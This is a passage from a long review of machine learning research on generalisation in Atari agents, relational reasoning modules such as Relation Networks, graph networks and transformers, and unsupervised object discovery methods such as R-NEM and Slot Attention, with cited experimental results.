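Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, used Breakout to test flexibility. They trained A3C, a successor to the DQN, on the standard game and then had it play altered layouts without further training. In one layout they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and in another they put a wall in the middle of the screen that the player had to aim around.

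They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick. It chooses its moves by working backwards from a possible reward to the actions that would produce it. With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points and the Schema Network averaged 41.4. With the wall, A3C averaged 9.6 and the Schema Network averaged 35.2.

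The Schema Network had an advantage because it received a list of objects and did not have to find them in the pixels. So Kansky and colleagues trained another copy of A3C with the same information. It scored 11.1 with the raised paddle and 8.0 with the wall, still far behind the Schema Network. Knowing where the objects are was not enough to close the gap, which is some support for including causal models on the list. But we don't know how much A3C's score dropped, because there is no score for it on unaltered Breakout. A3C also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what the DQN got for each game, so it may never have played well.

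Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later avoided that problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They took agents that had trained on 200 million frames per game, including the DQN, and tested them on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most of the variations made the game easier or changed only colours. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped all the cars.

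Every type of agent did worse overall on the variations. Pong, a simple tennis game, shows why. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can tell how high the ball is from the paddle's position. Earlier research found that agents rely on this shortcut. When the opponent stands still while the ball comes towards the agent, the game is no harder for a person, but the agent loses the cue it has been using.

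Blüml and colleagues also had 128 people play 15 of the games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice and a test on the original, the players generally coped with the changed version. The researchers had picked variations that caused trouble for most agents, so the comparison can't show how often people adapt better than agents. Some agents also handled the changes fairly well. The agent IMPALA lost points but still averaged above the expert human level on the variations, and a type of agent that works with a list of objects lost only about 20%. These results fit the prediction that agents like the DQN would be inflexible, but Lake and colleagues had called the effect of such changes "devastating", which was too strong for some of the DQN's successors.

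### Taking away people's prior knowledge

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, ran the reverse experiment by putting human players at a disadvantage. They designed a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways without changing its rules or layout. They recruited 120 new players for each version and gave them no instructions.

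People finished the original game in 1.8 minutes on average. When plain coloured blocks replaced the key, the spikes and the other objects, hiding what they were for, the average rose to 4.3 minutes. When decoy blocks also covered the platforms, hiding where the objects were, it rose to 7.7 minutes. With all the visual cues gone, people needed 20 minutes and died 40 times, compared with about three deaths in the original. Many gave up, so the average probably understates the difficulty.

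To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to process visually, Dubey and colleagues ran a learning agent on versions of a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, or where they were, did not significantly affect the agent's performance. But it needed almost twice as many actions when the platforms no longer looked like each other and neither did the ladders, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things.

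Prior knowledge about objects therefore explains much of people's speed, though apparently not all of it. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent needed about 4 million. At the same rate of pressing keys, people who played the hardest version of the larger game for 20 minutes would have taken roughly 60,000 actions, still far fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. But those players still knew that things fall and that games have goals, so prior knowledge may also explain part of the remaining gap.

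The same knowledge can mislead people. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found rewards hidden in the empty space and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### Atari agents since 2016

The criticism about low scores was the first to stop applying. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Earlier agents had done badly on games where rewards are rare. Agent57 learns a range of policies, from ones that mostly explore to ones that mostly collect points, and during training it adjusts which ones it uses.

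The benchmark is lower than it sounds. It represents a person with about two hours of play, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also found that no agent averaged even 80% of the human world records. Agent57 also needed far more experience than the DQN had. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced a more economical agent called MEME and gave scores for both at different stages of training. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) tested agents that got only about two hours of play. The game Alien appears in both sets of results:

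| Player | Experience of the game | Score on Alien |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | about 2 hours | 7,128 |
| Best 2026 agent in the two-hour test | about 2 hours | 1,205 |
| MEME | about 926 hours | 41,049 |
| Agent57 | about 4,600 hours | 3,094 |
| Agent57 | about 47 years | 252,890 |

After more than six months of continuous play, Agent57 still scored lower than a person with two hours of practice. It eventually scored about 35 times as high as the person. The scores come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

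The two-hour test, known as Atari 100k, addresses the complaint about how much experience agents need. It covers 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts to 1.85 hours of play. The best agent on it in mid-2025 was EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of the game and searches through possible futures before each move. This also partly answers the call for model-building, although the test measures only the ordinary score and doesn't require an agent to use its model for another goal. Two hours is still too little for some agents on some games, such as Alien.

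Neither kind of progress changed the practice of training for one game at a time. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) still reported separate training runs for each game, each using 200 million frames, the same number as DQN.

Other researchers built single networks that could play many games. Lake and colleagues knew of one in 2016, but it gave only modest help in learning new games. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, used one set of parameters to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned by imitating recordings, and the Atari recordings came from agents that had each learned a single game through reinforcement learning. This result answers the objection that every game needs its own network, but someone still had to train a specialist on each game first.

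Researchers now test language models on video games too. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), for example, challenges them to finish games as fast as possible. Anyone can tell a language model in words to get the lowest possible score, without retraining it, though it may still play badly. Its training text also contains a lot about games and ordinary objects, so it starts a new game with some of the prior knowledge that the DQN lacked.

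## Relation Networks: learning relations from labelled questions

The DQN had no part designed for comparing one object with another. In June 2017 another DeepMind team, Santoro and colleagues, published the Relation Network, a small module for this purpose that engineers can attach to other neural networks. It is only a partial test of the argument for unsupervised relational reasoning. Nobody told the module which relations to look for, but it learned from hundreds of thousands of questions labelled with the right answers.

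### How the module works

The module applies one function to every pair of objects, adds up the results, and passes the total to another function:

RN(*O*) = *f*( Σ *g*(*a*, *b*) ), summed over every pair of objects *a*, *b* in *O*

- *O* is the set of objects, each represented by a list of numbers.
- *g* is a small neural network that takes two objects and outputs a list of numbers, which can record how the two are related.
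- *f* is another small network, which turns the total into an answer.

When there is a question, *g* receives it along with each pair, because the question determines which relations matter. Training adjusts *g* and *f* together.

Suppose a picture contains a grey square, a red circle, a blue square and a green circle, and the question is which object is furthest from the grey one. Counting each object paired with itself, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs. After training, the module could work like this:

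1. If the first object in a pair isn't grey, *g* outputs only zeros. That takes care of 12 pairs.
2. For the other four, *g* measures the distance and writes it in a place reserved for the colour of the second object: 3 for red, 7 for blue, 5 for green, and 0 for grey itself.
3. Adding up all 16 outputs gives a list with 3 in the red place, 7 in the blue place and 5 in the green place.
4. *f* finds the largest number and answers "blue".

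A real network probably won't learn a solution this neat, but the example shows how the module can answer a question about the whole picture even though *g* never receives more than two objects at once.

Using the same *g* for every pair saves data, because whatever it learns about distance from the grey and red objects also applies to the blue and green ones. An ordinary network receives all the objects together and has separate parameters for each position in its input, so it would have to learn to measure distance separately for positions 1 and 2, positions 1 and 3, and so on. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, give the example of four balls with a spring between every two. With a shared function, one scene provides 4 × 3 = 12 training examples of what a spring does.

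The order of the objects doesn't affect the sum, just as 3 + 7 + 5 equals 5 + 3 + 7. This suits a scene, where no object is naturally first or last. Four objects can be listed in 24 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. In the worst case, an ordinary network has to learn each order as a new problem.

### Results on pictures, stories and hidden springs

The main test was CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-rendered scenes that includes the earlier brown sphere example. A convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns all over an image, first reduced each picture to an 8 × 8 grid. The Relation Network then treated each of the 64 cells as an object, which made 4,096 pairs of objects per question.

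| Accuracy on CLEVR | All questions | Comparing attributes | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | 95.5% | 97.1% | 90.1% |
| People | 92.6% | 96.0% | 86.7% |
| Best earlier published model | 68.5% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| The same model, tuned by Santoro and colleagues | 76.6% | 75.4% | 64.4% |
| Guessing from the type of question | 41.8% | 51.3% | 34.6% |

On questions that compare attributes, such as whether a cube and a cylinder are made of the same material, the earlier model did hardly better than a program that had no access to the picture. Much of that failure came from poor tuning, since a better-tuned version scored 23 points higher on these questions. The Relation Network's overall lead is therefore fairly estimated at 19 points, measured against the tuned version, rather than the 27 that Santoro and colleagues emphasised.

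CLEVR mixes relational questions with others, so the researchers also made a simpler set called Sort-of-CLEVR. Each picture has six flat shapes in six colours, with ten questions about single objects and ten about relations. The Relation Network scored above 94% on both kinds. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary network that had more parameters, the new version did as well on single objects but reached only 63% on relations. It scored 52.3% when asked for the shape of the object nearest to or furthest from another, which is about what guessing would achieve, since every shape was either a square or a circle.

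The module also worked on text. The bAbI tasks are 20 sets of very short stories with questions, such as where the football is after Sandra has picked it up and gone to the office. A model passes a task if it scores more than 95%. The Relation Network passed 18 tasks, and one earlier model had passed 19. The Relation Network fell furthest below the pass mark, by 11.5 points, on questions that require combining three facts, as one might expect from a module that compares sentences in pairs.

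The experiment closest to learning relations without labels used ten simulated balls on a table, some of them joined by invisible springs or rigid links. The network received only the balls' colours and their positions at 16 moments, and had to count the separate groups they formed. The training answers gave the number of groups but not which balls belonged together, so the network had to infer the links in order to count. It was right for 95% of scenes, while an ordinary network of similar size did no better than chance.

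### What the experiments left out

The CLEVR network trained on 699,989 questions about 70,000 scenes, along with the correct answers. These answers are easy to generate when a program draws the scenes and records where everything is, but nobody has them for ordinary life.

The term "objects" was generous too. Each one was a cell of the grid, which could contain half a sphere, two cubes or an empty stretch of floor, although DeepMind's *A neural approach to relational reasoning* (2017), written for the public, said the network had to work out for itself what counts as an object. This made little difference to accuracy on CLEVR. When Santoro and colleagues gave the module a list of the real objects with their positions and colours, it scored 96.4%, only about a point more than it did with pictures. Its mistakes on pictures tended to come when one object hid much of another or when exact positions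 mattered. In one scene it counted three things to the left of a brown ball when there were four.

The test scenes also came from the same program as the training scenes, with the same shapes, colours and materials. A high score could therefore mean that the network had learned "same size" as a general idea, or only what same-sized CLEVR objects look like.

Santoro and colleagues suggested that networks without a relational part might be "completely incapable" of even very simple relational tasks. Within three months, *FiLM* (2017) provided evidence against this. It introduced a method that uses the question to adjust how strongly an image network responds to each kind of visual feature. The method has no built-in step for comparing pairs, yet it cut the error rate on CLEVR from the Relation Network's 4.5% to 2.3%, so the Relation Network wasn't necessary for CLEVR.

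### Graph networks

Every learning system has inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others. A convolutional network, for example, is built on the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture. Battaglia and colleagues use the term "relational inductive bias" for assumptions about how things interact. They proposed a general design called the graph network so that designers could choose these assumptions to fit the problem.

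A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, between some of them. To predict how balls on springs will move, the balls are the nodes and the springs are the edges. One round of computation has three main steps:

1. For each edge, the network computes something from the two nodes it joins, such as the force of the spring.
2. For each node, it adds up the results from that node's edges and updates the node, for instance by changing the ball's speed.
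3. It combines everything into a description of the whole system, such as its total energy.

The Relation Network is a special case of a graph network that includes every possible edge and skips the middle step. Other graph networks can leave edges out. For example, the designer of a solar system model might ignore the pull between moons of different planets. Information can still travel between distant nodes, because each round carries it one edge further.

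A graph network applies the same functions to every node and edge, so once trained it can handle a system with more parts than it was trained on. Battaglia and colleagues cite an earlier network of this type that predicted the motion of physical systems with half or double the number of objects in its training data. This supports the claim that separate representations of objects and relations help with new combinations. But somebody had to supply the objects, and Battaglia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no single method could reliably extract them from raw images or other sensory data. They also had not settled how a graph network should split one node into several when an object breaks.

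### Relations and physics in a building task

In *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines*, Hamrick, Allen and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the value of relational structure from that of knowing physics. The task was to glue blocks together to keep an unstable tower standing. Players lost a point each time they used glue, earned a point for each block that didn't move, and got a ten-point bonus for saving the whole tower with as little glue as possible. The 25 people who finished averaged 900 points out of a possible 1,977.

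The researchers compared four programs, each of which had an advantage over the one before:

- An ordinary network with no relational structure scored below the human average.
- A graph network that considered every pair of blocks scored about 884 points more than the ordinary network, which put it above the human average.
- A graph network that was also told which blocks were touching gained another 183 points.
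- A program with a perfect physics simulator, which it used to test each possible use of glue, gained another 156 points.

Hamrick and colleagues concluded that relational knowledge may matter more than explicit physical knowledge in problems like this one. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the order of the comparison favours it. The graph networks had already trained on hundreds of thousands of towers before the simulator came in, and had presumably learned a lot about which ones fall. The 156 points therefore measure only what perfect physics added to learned physics. The simulator program also chose its glue one piece at a time, without planning ahead, so it didn't make full use of its knowledge. A safer reading is that a network with the right relational structure could learn the physics it needed, while the ordinary network's training wasn't enough to make up for lacking that structure.

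The relational structure also helped with tower sizes that were left out of training. The graph network given information about which blocks were touching did as well as before on towers of seven and ten blocks, even though it had trained on neither size. The network that considered every pair of blocks could handle towers of seven but did poorly on towers of ten, which were larger than any it had trained on.

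### Puzzles outside the training range

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a network could apply a relation to unfamiliar material. It used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing, and the solver picks it from eight candidates. The relation might be that the number of shapes grows along each row, or that the third panel in a row contains whatever appears in exactly one of the first two.

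Their model put each candidate into the gap and used a Relation Network to compare all the panels in pairs and score the result. After training on 1.2 million puzzles it solved 62.6% of new ones of the same kind. A strong image network called ResNet-50 solved 42.0%, and guessing would give 12.5%. Barrett and colleagues then changed the test puzzles in specific ways:

| What was new in the test puzzles | Accuracy on puzzles like those in training | Accuracy on the test puzzles |
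|---|---|---|
| Only the individual puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes or shades between the familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Familiar rules in new pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Sizes or shades beyond the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The model could recombine rules to some extent, since 41.9% is well above chance. But after training on rules about the colour of lines, it did no better than guessing when similar rules applied to the colour of shapes. Barrett and colleagues remark that a person who could do one would almost certainly have no trouble with the other.

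Training the model to name the rule as well as the answer raised accuracy to 76.9% on ordinary puzzles and 56.3% on new pairs of rules. It didn't help beyond the familiar range, where the score was 15.5%. Barrett and colleagues suspected that the network might be unable to perceive sizes and shades it had never met. If so, part of the collapse was a failure of vision and is little evidence of how well the network grasped "increasing". The model also received the panels as separate images, a form of help that people might overlook. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020), a review of such experiments, stresses how heavily the model relied on this.

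Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, soon raised the score on ordinary puzzles from 62.6% to 98.0% by stacking several layers of pairwise comparison and changing how the network encoded its input. This shows that networks can learn these rules from examples, but not whether they can apply them to new material.

Neural networks struggled even with the simplest relation, whether two objects are the same. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) describes tests in which leading networks trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of "same" and "different" but could not apply the idea to new objects, which birds and primates can do.

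### The relational bottleneck

The design of the Relation Network suggests a reason for such failures. The function *g* receives a full description of both objects, so it can learn that a red square next to another red square means "yes". This rule works in training but doesn't help with green hexagons.

*An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PrediNet, a network that outputs only the locations of objects and the differences between them. PrediNet selects 32 pairs of objects in a picture and places both objects in each pair on 16 learned scales. It then subtracts one object's position on each scale from the other's, which gives 512 differences. Each difference corresponds to a simple statement in logic, such as "these two objects are 0.1 apart on scale 5".

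The researchers tested PrediNet on shapes and colours that had not appeared in training. After equal training on five tasks, it was the only network to score over 90% on all of them, ahead of a Relation Network and a network based on attention. In a harder test, the networks learned to recognise patterns in columns of objects. The researchers then froze everything except the final stage and retrained that stage on patterns in rows. PrediNet reached 85%, while the other four networks stayed at chance. In another transfer test, however, PrediNet beat only two of the four. When the researchers added it to an agent for the 57 Atari games, the agent played about as well as before, with 69% fewer parameters.

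Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) turned this approach into a general principle in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations through to the later stages of a network. It is usually built with an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds the results. With suitable lists, two pictures of the same thing give 1 and pictures of different things give 0. The sequence dog, cat, dog then produces the same table as plane, car, plane, with only the first and third items matching. Since the later stages receive only this table, whatever they learn from the animals also applies to the vehicles.

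One network of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, learned rules such as "the third item is the same as the first". When Webb and colleagues withheld 95 of 100 shapes from training and tested on those, it was the only one of seven networks that generalised well. The other six included the Relation Network and a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Webb and colleagues also report that the Emergent Symbol Binding Network could learn some relational patterns from as few as four examples, where standard networks need thousands.

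A strict bottleneck also discards information that people use. A table of matches could not answer the CLEVR question about the size of the brown sphere. Webb and colleagues accept that human reasoning depends on content as well as abstract patterns, and they suggest letting a controlled amount of other information through.

### Attention also compares every pair

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in the same month as the Relation Network, as a system for translation. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its central operation is called attention. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, sets out a slightly simplified version. For each token *i*, the network does the following:

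1. It computes a "query" from token *i* and a "key" from every token *j*, each of them a list of numbers.
2. It takes the inner product of the query with each key, which gives a score for every pair.
3. It converts the scores into positive weights *w*(*i*, *j*) that add up to 1.
4. It computes a "value" from every token and adds these up according to the weights: the sum of *w*(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*) over all *j*.

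In "the cat pushed the cup and it broke", the query from "it" might match the key from "cup" best. With weights of 0.8 for "cup", 0.1 for "cat" and 0.1 for everything else, the updated representation of "it" would consist mostly of information about the cup. A transformer does this with several sets of queries and keys at once, so it can track different relations, and repeats the process through many layers.

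This is close to the Relation Network's formula, with *w*(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*) in place of *g*(*a*, *b*) and a separate sum for each token. Battaglia and colleagues described attention as a form of graph network in 2018, and *X-LogSMask* (2026) proves that a standard transformer layer is one round of computation on a graph in which every token has an edge to every other. Most language models leave out half of the edges, because each token may draw only on itself and earlier ones. But attention isn't a relational bottleneck, because only the weights come from comparing tokens, while the values carry the tokens' own content. A transformer can therefore learn the same kind of shortcut as a Relation Network.

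In 2017 it was easy to confuse two claims about what a network needs in order to learn relations. The first is that it needs some way to compare things in pairs. The success of transformers can't refute this, because they compare things in pairs in every layer. The second is that it needs a special module for relations, or a restriction like the bottleneck, and the evidence now counts against this claim. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) found that image transformers with no added relational module could, under certain conditions, tell "same" from "different" with nearly 100% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, though they had first trained on a huge collection of pictures with captions. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that even convolutional networks, which have no attention,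 can learn the relation if they are trained to learn from many related tasks.

The remaining case for special modules is mostly about data. Webb and colleagues accept that language models have acquired abstract abilities without a bottleneck, but point out that the models needed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Joshi likewise cites evidence that transformers can learn the assumptions built into graph networks if they train at sufficient scale. He also gives hardware as a reason for transformers' dominance, separate from how well they learn relations. Attention over all pairs consists of large matrix multiplications, which current chips do very fast, while graph networks that follow only selected edges are typically orders of magnitude slower to train.

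## Finding objects and their interactions without labels

The Relation Network learned from questions with labelled answers, and graph networks for physics started from a ready-made list of objects. Infants learn about objects without either, so researchers built systems to test whether machines could do the same using only pictures or video.

### The binding problem

A network that represents several objects at once has to keep track of which features belong to which object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this problem with fruit. Suppose a network has one unit each for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". A picture of a red apple and a green pear switches on all four units, but so does a picture of a green apple and a red pear, so the later stages of the network can't tell the two pictures apart.

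A network could avoid this confusion by having a separate unit for every combination, such as "red apple". But ten colours and ten kinds of fruit would then need 100 units instead of 20, and nothing the network learned about red apples would carry over to red pears. Sharing features between objects lets a network handle new combinations, but it also causes the confusion.

Greff and colleagues divide the problem into three parts: separating the input into objects, storing each object's features without mixing them up, and using the objects to make new inferences. Even the first part is hard to define. People easily see a tree, a hole or a river as one thing, but it is difficult to say what makes each of them one.

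They also argued that the binding problem was the underlying cause of neural networks' poor generalisation, including A3C's failure on altered versions of Breakout. This is hard to test because several of the failures have other possible explanations, such as A3C's short training.

### Learning about bouncing balls from video

Peter Battaglia and others at DeepMind introduced the interaction network, an early graph network for physics, in 2016. It takes a list of objects with their positions, speeds and other properties, and predicts how each one will move next. The list usually has to come from the physics program that generated the data.

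Van Steenkiste, Greff and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Neural Expectation Maximization*, tried to remove that requirement. Their system, R-NEM, has a fixed number of groups, each represented by a list of numbers. For every frame of a video, it does the following:

1. It predicts the next frame separately from each group's numbers, so five groups give five predictions for every pixel.
2. When the next frame arrives, it divides each pixel among the groups according to how well they predicted it.
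3. It updates each group's numbers, using the pixels assigned to that group and the effects of the other groups on it.

Suppose two groups predict a pixel that turns out to be white. If the first group gave white a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1, the first group gets 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% of the pixel. A group that starts slightly better at predicting one ball therefore gets more of that ball's pixels, which helps it predict the ball even better.

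For the third step, R-NEM uses a version of the Relation Network's sum over pairs. The total effect on group *k* is

Σ *α*(*k*, *i*) × *e*(*k*, *i*), summed over every other group *i*

Here *e*(*k*, *i*) is the effect of group *i* on group *k*, and *α*(*k*, *i*) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much group *i* matters to group *k* at that moment. Small neural networks compute both. Training adjusts these networks to improve R-NEM's predictions, without any labels for where the balls are or when they collide.

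Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained R-NEM on 50,000 short videos of four balls bouncing off each other and the walls. Its grouping of pixels scored 0.8 on the adjusted Rand index, where random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match with the real objects scores 1. R-NEM also predicted the videos better than ordinary recurrent networks, which carry information from frame to frame but have no separate groups. The value of *α* rose above zero when two balls collided, so R-NEM had learned from the videos that balls affect each other on contact.

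The researchers then tested R-NEM on videos of six to eight balls without retraining it, and it again predicted best. The LSTM, one of the recurrent networks, did much worse than before relative to simply predicting that nothing moves. Removing *α* from R-NEM made no difference with four balls but worsened its predictions with more, probably because the sum over pairs then grew larger than any in training. R-NEM's success with extra balls, like Stanić and Schmidhuber's later result with R-SQAIR, supports the claim that representing objects separately helps with new combinations, though only for balls on a plain background.

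In another test, an invisible curtain hid part of the scene. In one video, a ball hit another while behind the curtain, and R-NEM correctly predicted that it would come out at the bottom rather than the left. Van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that R-NEM "has a notion of object permanence". On average, its advantage over the LSTM was less striking than in this example. R-NEM's prediction error was 46.2, compared with 59.3 for the LSTM, and for colliding balls alone the errors were 2.33 and 2.72. The LSTM, which has no built-in groups, could therefore also keep track of hidden balls, though less accurately.

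R-NEM had more trouble with the Atari game Space Invaders. It had only four groups for dozens of aliens, so it grouped every other column of aliens with the player's spaceship, apparently because they moved alike. Training became unstable with more than ten groups, and complex backgrounds also caused problems. Van Steenkiste and colleagues also pointed out that the right grouping can depend on a person's purpose. For example, a stack of chairs is one object to someone moving it but several to someone counting the chairs.

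### Slot Attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, presented a simpler and faster method for single pictures. A convolutional network first turns the picture into a list of features for each location. The system also has a number of slots, each of which is a list of numbers that can hold any object. The slots start with random values, and the system then repeats these steps, usually three times:

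1. It computes a score for every location and slot, using queries and keys as a transformer does. Here the slots supply the queries and the locations supply the keys.
2. It converts each location's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots. If one slot gets more of a location, the others get less.
3. For each slot, it divides the shares by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the features of the locations.
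4. A small network updates the slot with this average.

If *M*(*i*, *j*) is the score for location *i* and slot *j*, the share is e^*M*(*i*, *j*) divided by the sum of e^*M*(*i*, *l*) over all slots *l*. The second step is the main difference from a transformer, where the weights for each query add up to 1 across the inputs. Under that rule, every slot could take the same object and leave the others out.

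Suppose a picture has three locations. The first two are on a red ball and the third is on a blue box. There are two slots, A and B, and their random starting values happen to give these scores:

| Location | Score for A | Score for B | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red ball) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 (red ball) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 (blue box) | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

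Slot A's shares add up to 1.73. Dividing each share by this total gives weights of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. Slot B's shares add up to 1.27, so its weights are 0.09, 0.21 and 0.69. If one of the features is redness, which is 1 on the ball and 0 on the box, its average is 0.93 for slot A and about 0.3 for slot B. In the next round, slot A should match the ball better than before and slot B should match the box better, so the shares move towards 1 and 0.

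Locatello and colleagues trained the system without labels by having it rebuild the picture. A second network draws each slot's object separately, along with a mask that marks where the object is, and the system combines the drawings. Training reduces the difference between the result and the original, pixel by pixel.

On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the masks matched the real objects almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.99 excluding the background. A version with ordinary network layers in place of Slot Attention scored 0.60. An earlier system, IODINE, also scored 0.99, but took about seven days to train on eight graphics chips, compared with one day for Slot Attention. The score barely changed when the researchers removed all colour from the scenes, so the system wasn't just sorting pixels by colour. But with plain white shapes on a black background, the score was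 only 0.69.

All slots start from the same random distribution, so engineers can add more after training. A system trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still separated objects well when it was given 11 slots and scenes of up to ten. But these scenes had plain backgrounds, and Locatello and colleagues expected their method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

Slot Attention finds objects but doesn't compare them. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Shanka Mondal and Jonathan Cohen built OCRA, a system that combines it with a relational bottleneck, which compares the objects in pairs. OCRA could apply rules such as "same" and "different" to shapes that were not in its training problems. The earlier Emergent Symbol Binding Network could also do this, but it had to be given objects one at a time, while OCRA found them in pictures containing several. People still supplied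 the right answers for the rules, so only the object-finding was unsupervised.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

R-NEM and Slot Attention need no labels, but their designers built in the assumption that a scene divides into groups. A theorem that Locatello and other colleagues published in 2019 shows that, without some assumption, a system cannot recover the independent factors that vary across a set of pictures, such as the size and brightness of a shape, from the pictures alone.

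Suppose size *s* and brightness *b* vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two other factors:

*u* = (*s* + *b*) ÷ √2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*) ÷ √2

These also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A shape with *s* = 1 and *b* = 1 has *u* ≈ 1.41 and *v* = 0, and anyone who knows *u* and *v* can calculate *s* and *b*. A program could therefore generate the same pictures, equally often, from either pair. Unlabelled pictures, however many, can't show that size and brightness are the "true" factors. By the theorem, any set of two or more independent, continuous factors has infinitely many alternatives in which every new factor mixes all the old ones.

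This rules out learning the true factors without any assumptions, but not learning them without labels. It also has little direct bearing on objects, because size and brightness are features of a shape, whereas finding objects means deciding which pixels belong together. And the theorem treats the pictures as separate samples, while a video also shows which pixels move together.

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) gives conditions under which a system can recover objects without labels. Roughly, each pixel must depend on only one object, and no object may consist of unrelated parts. Shadows, reflections and glass break the first condition, so the proof covers an idealised world. Still, it shows that fairly general assumptions can be enough, without telling the system what a ball or a chair is. A system that finds relations itself, as the argument for unsupervised relational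 reasoning requires, still has to start with some assumptions.

### Large vision models without slots

A vision transformer cuts a picture into a grid of patches and treats each patch as a token, without slots or groups. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether such networks still represent which patches belong to the same object. They froze trained networks and trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether two patches come from one object based on the network's internal representations of them.

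Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures to give consistent outputs for altered versions of the same picture. It reached only 76.3% with MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches. Neither network had labels, so most of the difference came from the choice of training task. Designers can use the training task to build in an assumption, in the sense of the 2019 theorem.

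The probe itself needed labelled examples, and a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the same-object signal by removing it from the network's internal representations. The network's performance got worse, which suggests that it relies on the signal.

However, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal fades as patches get farther apart. With DINOv3, a later version, the probe gave two patches of the same object a 0.69 probability of belonging together when they were close, and 0.44 when they were more than 15 patches apart. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind, such as two cars, than two objects of different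 kinds. These networks have learned a good deal about objects without slots, but they don't divide a picture cleanly into whole objects.

Networks that specialise in outlining objects do this much better. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, compared two of them, HQES and SAM, with recent slot methods on computer-generated pictures of 11 to 23 realistic objects. The best slot method's masks had an average overlap of 29.9% with the objects, compared with 63.8% for HQES and 69.7% for SAM, although neither network had trained on pictures of this type.

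But HQES and SAM learned from pictures that came with outlines of the objects. Their success shows that objects can be found without slots, but not whether they can be found without labels. Rubinstein and colleagues question whether object learning has to be unsupervised, and point out that infants learn from motion and depth, not only from still pictures. That is a good reason to give machines video, but a weaker reason to give them outlines, because motion and depth are not labels.

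Rubinstein and colleagues also tested whether the masks helped classify images. In one set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, a standard network was right 83.6% of the time on the hardest group of pictures. Cutting out the bird with HQES raised this to 96.0%, but only when the program used the correct answer to choose which object to cut out. When it had to choose without the answer, accuracy was 86.8%. High accuracy therefore depended on choosing the relevant object as well as finding it.

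### Binding errors in crowded pictures

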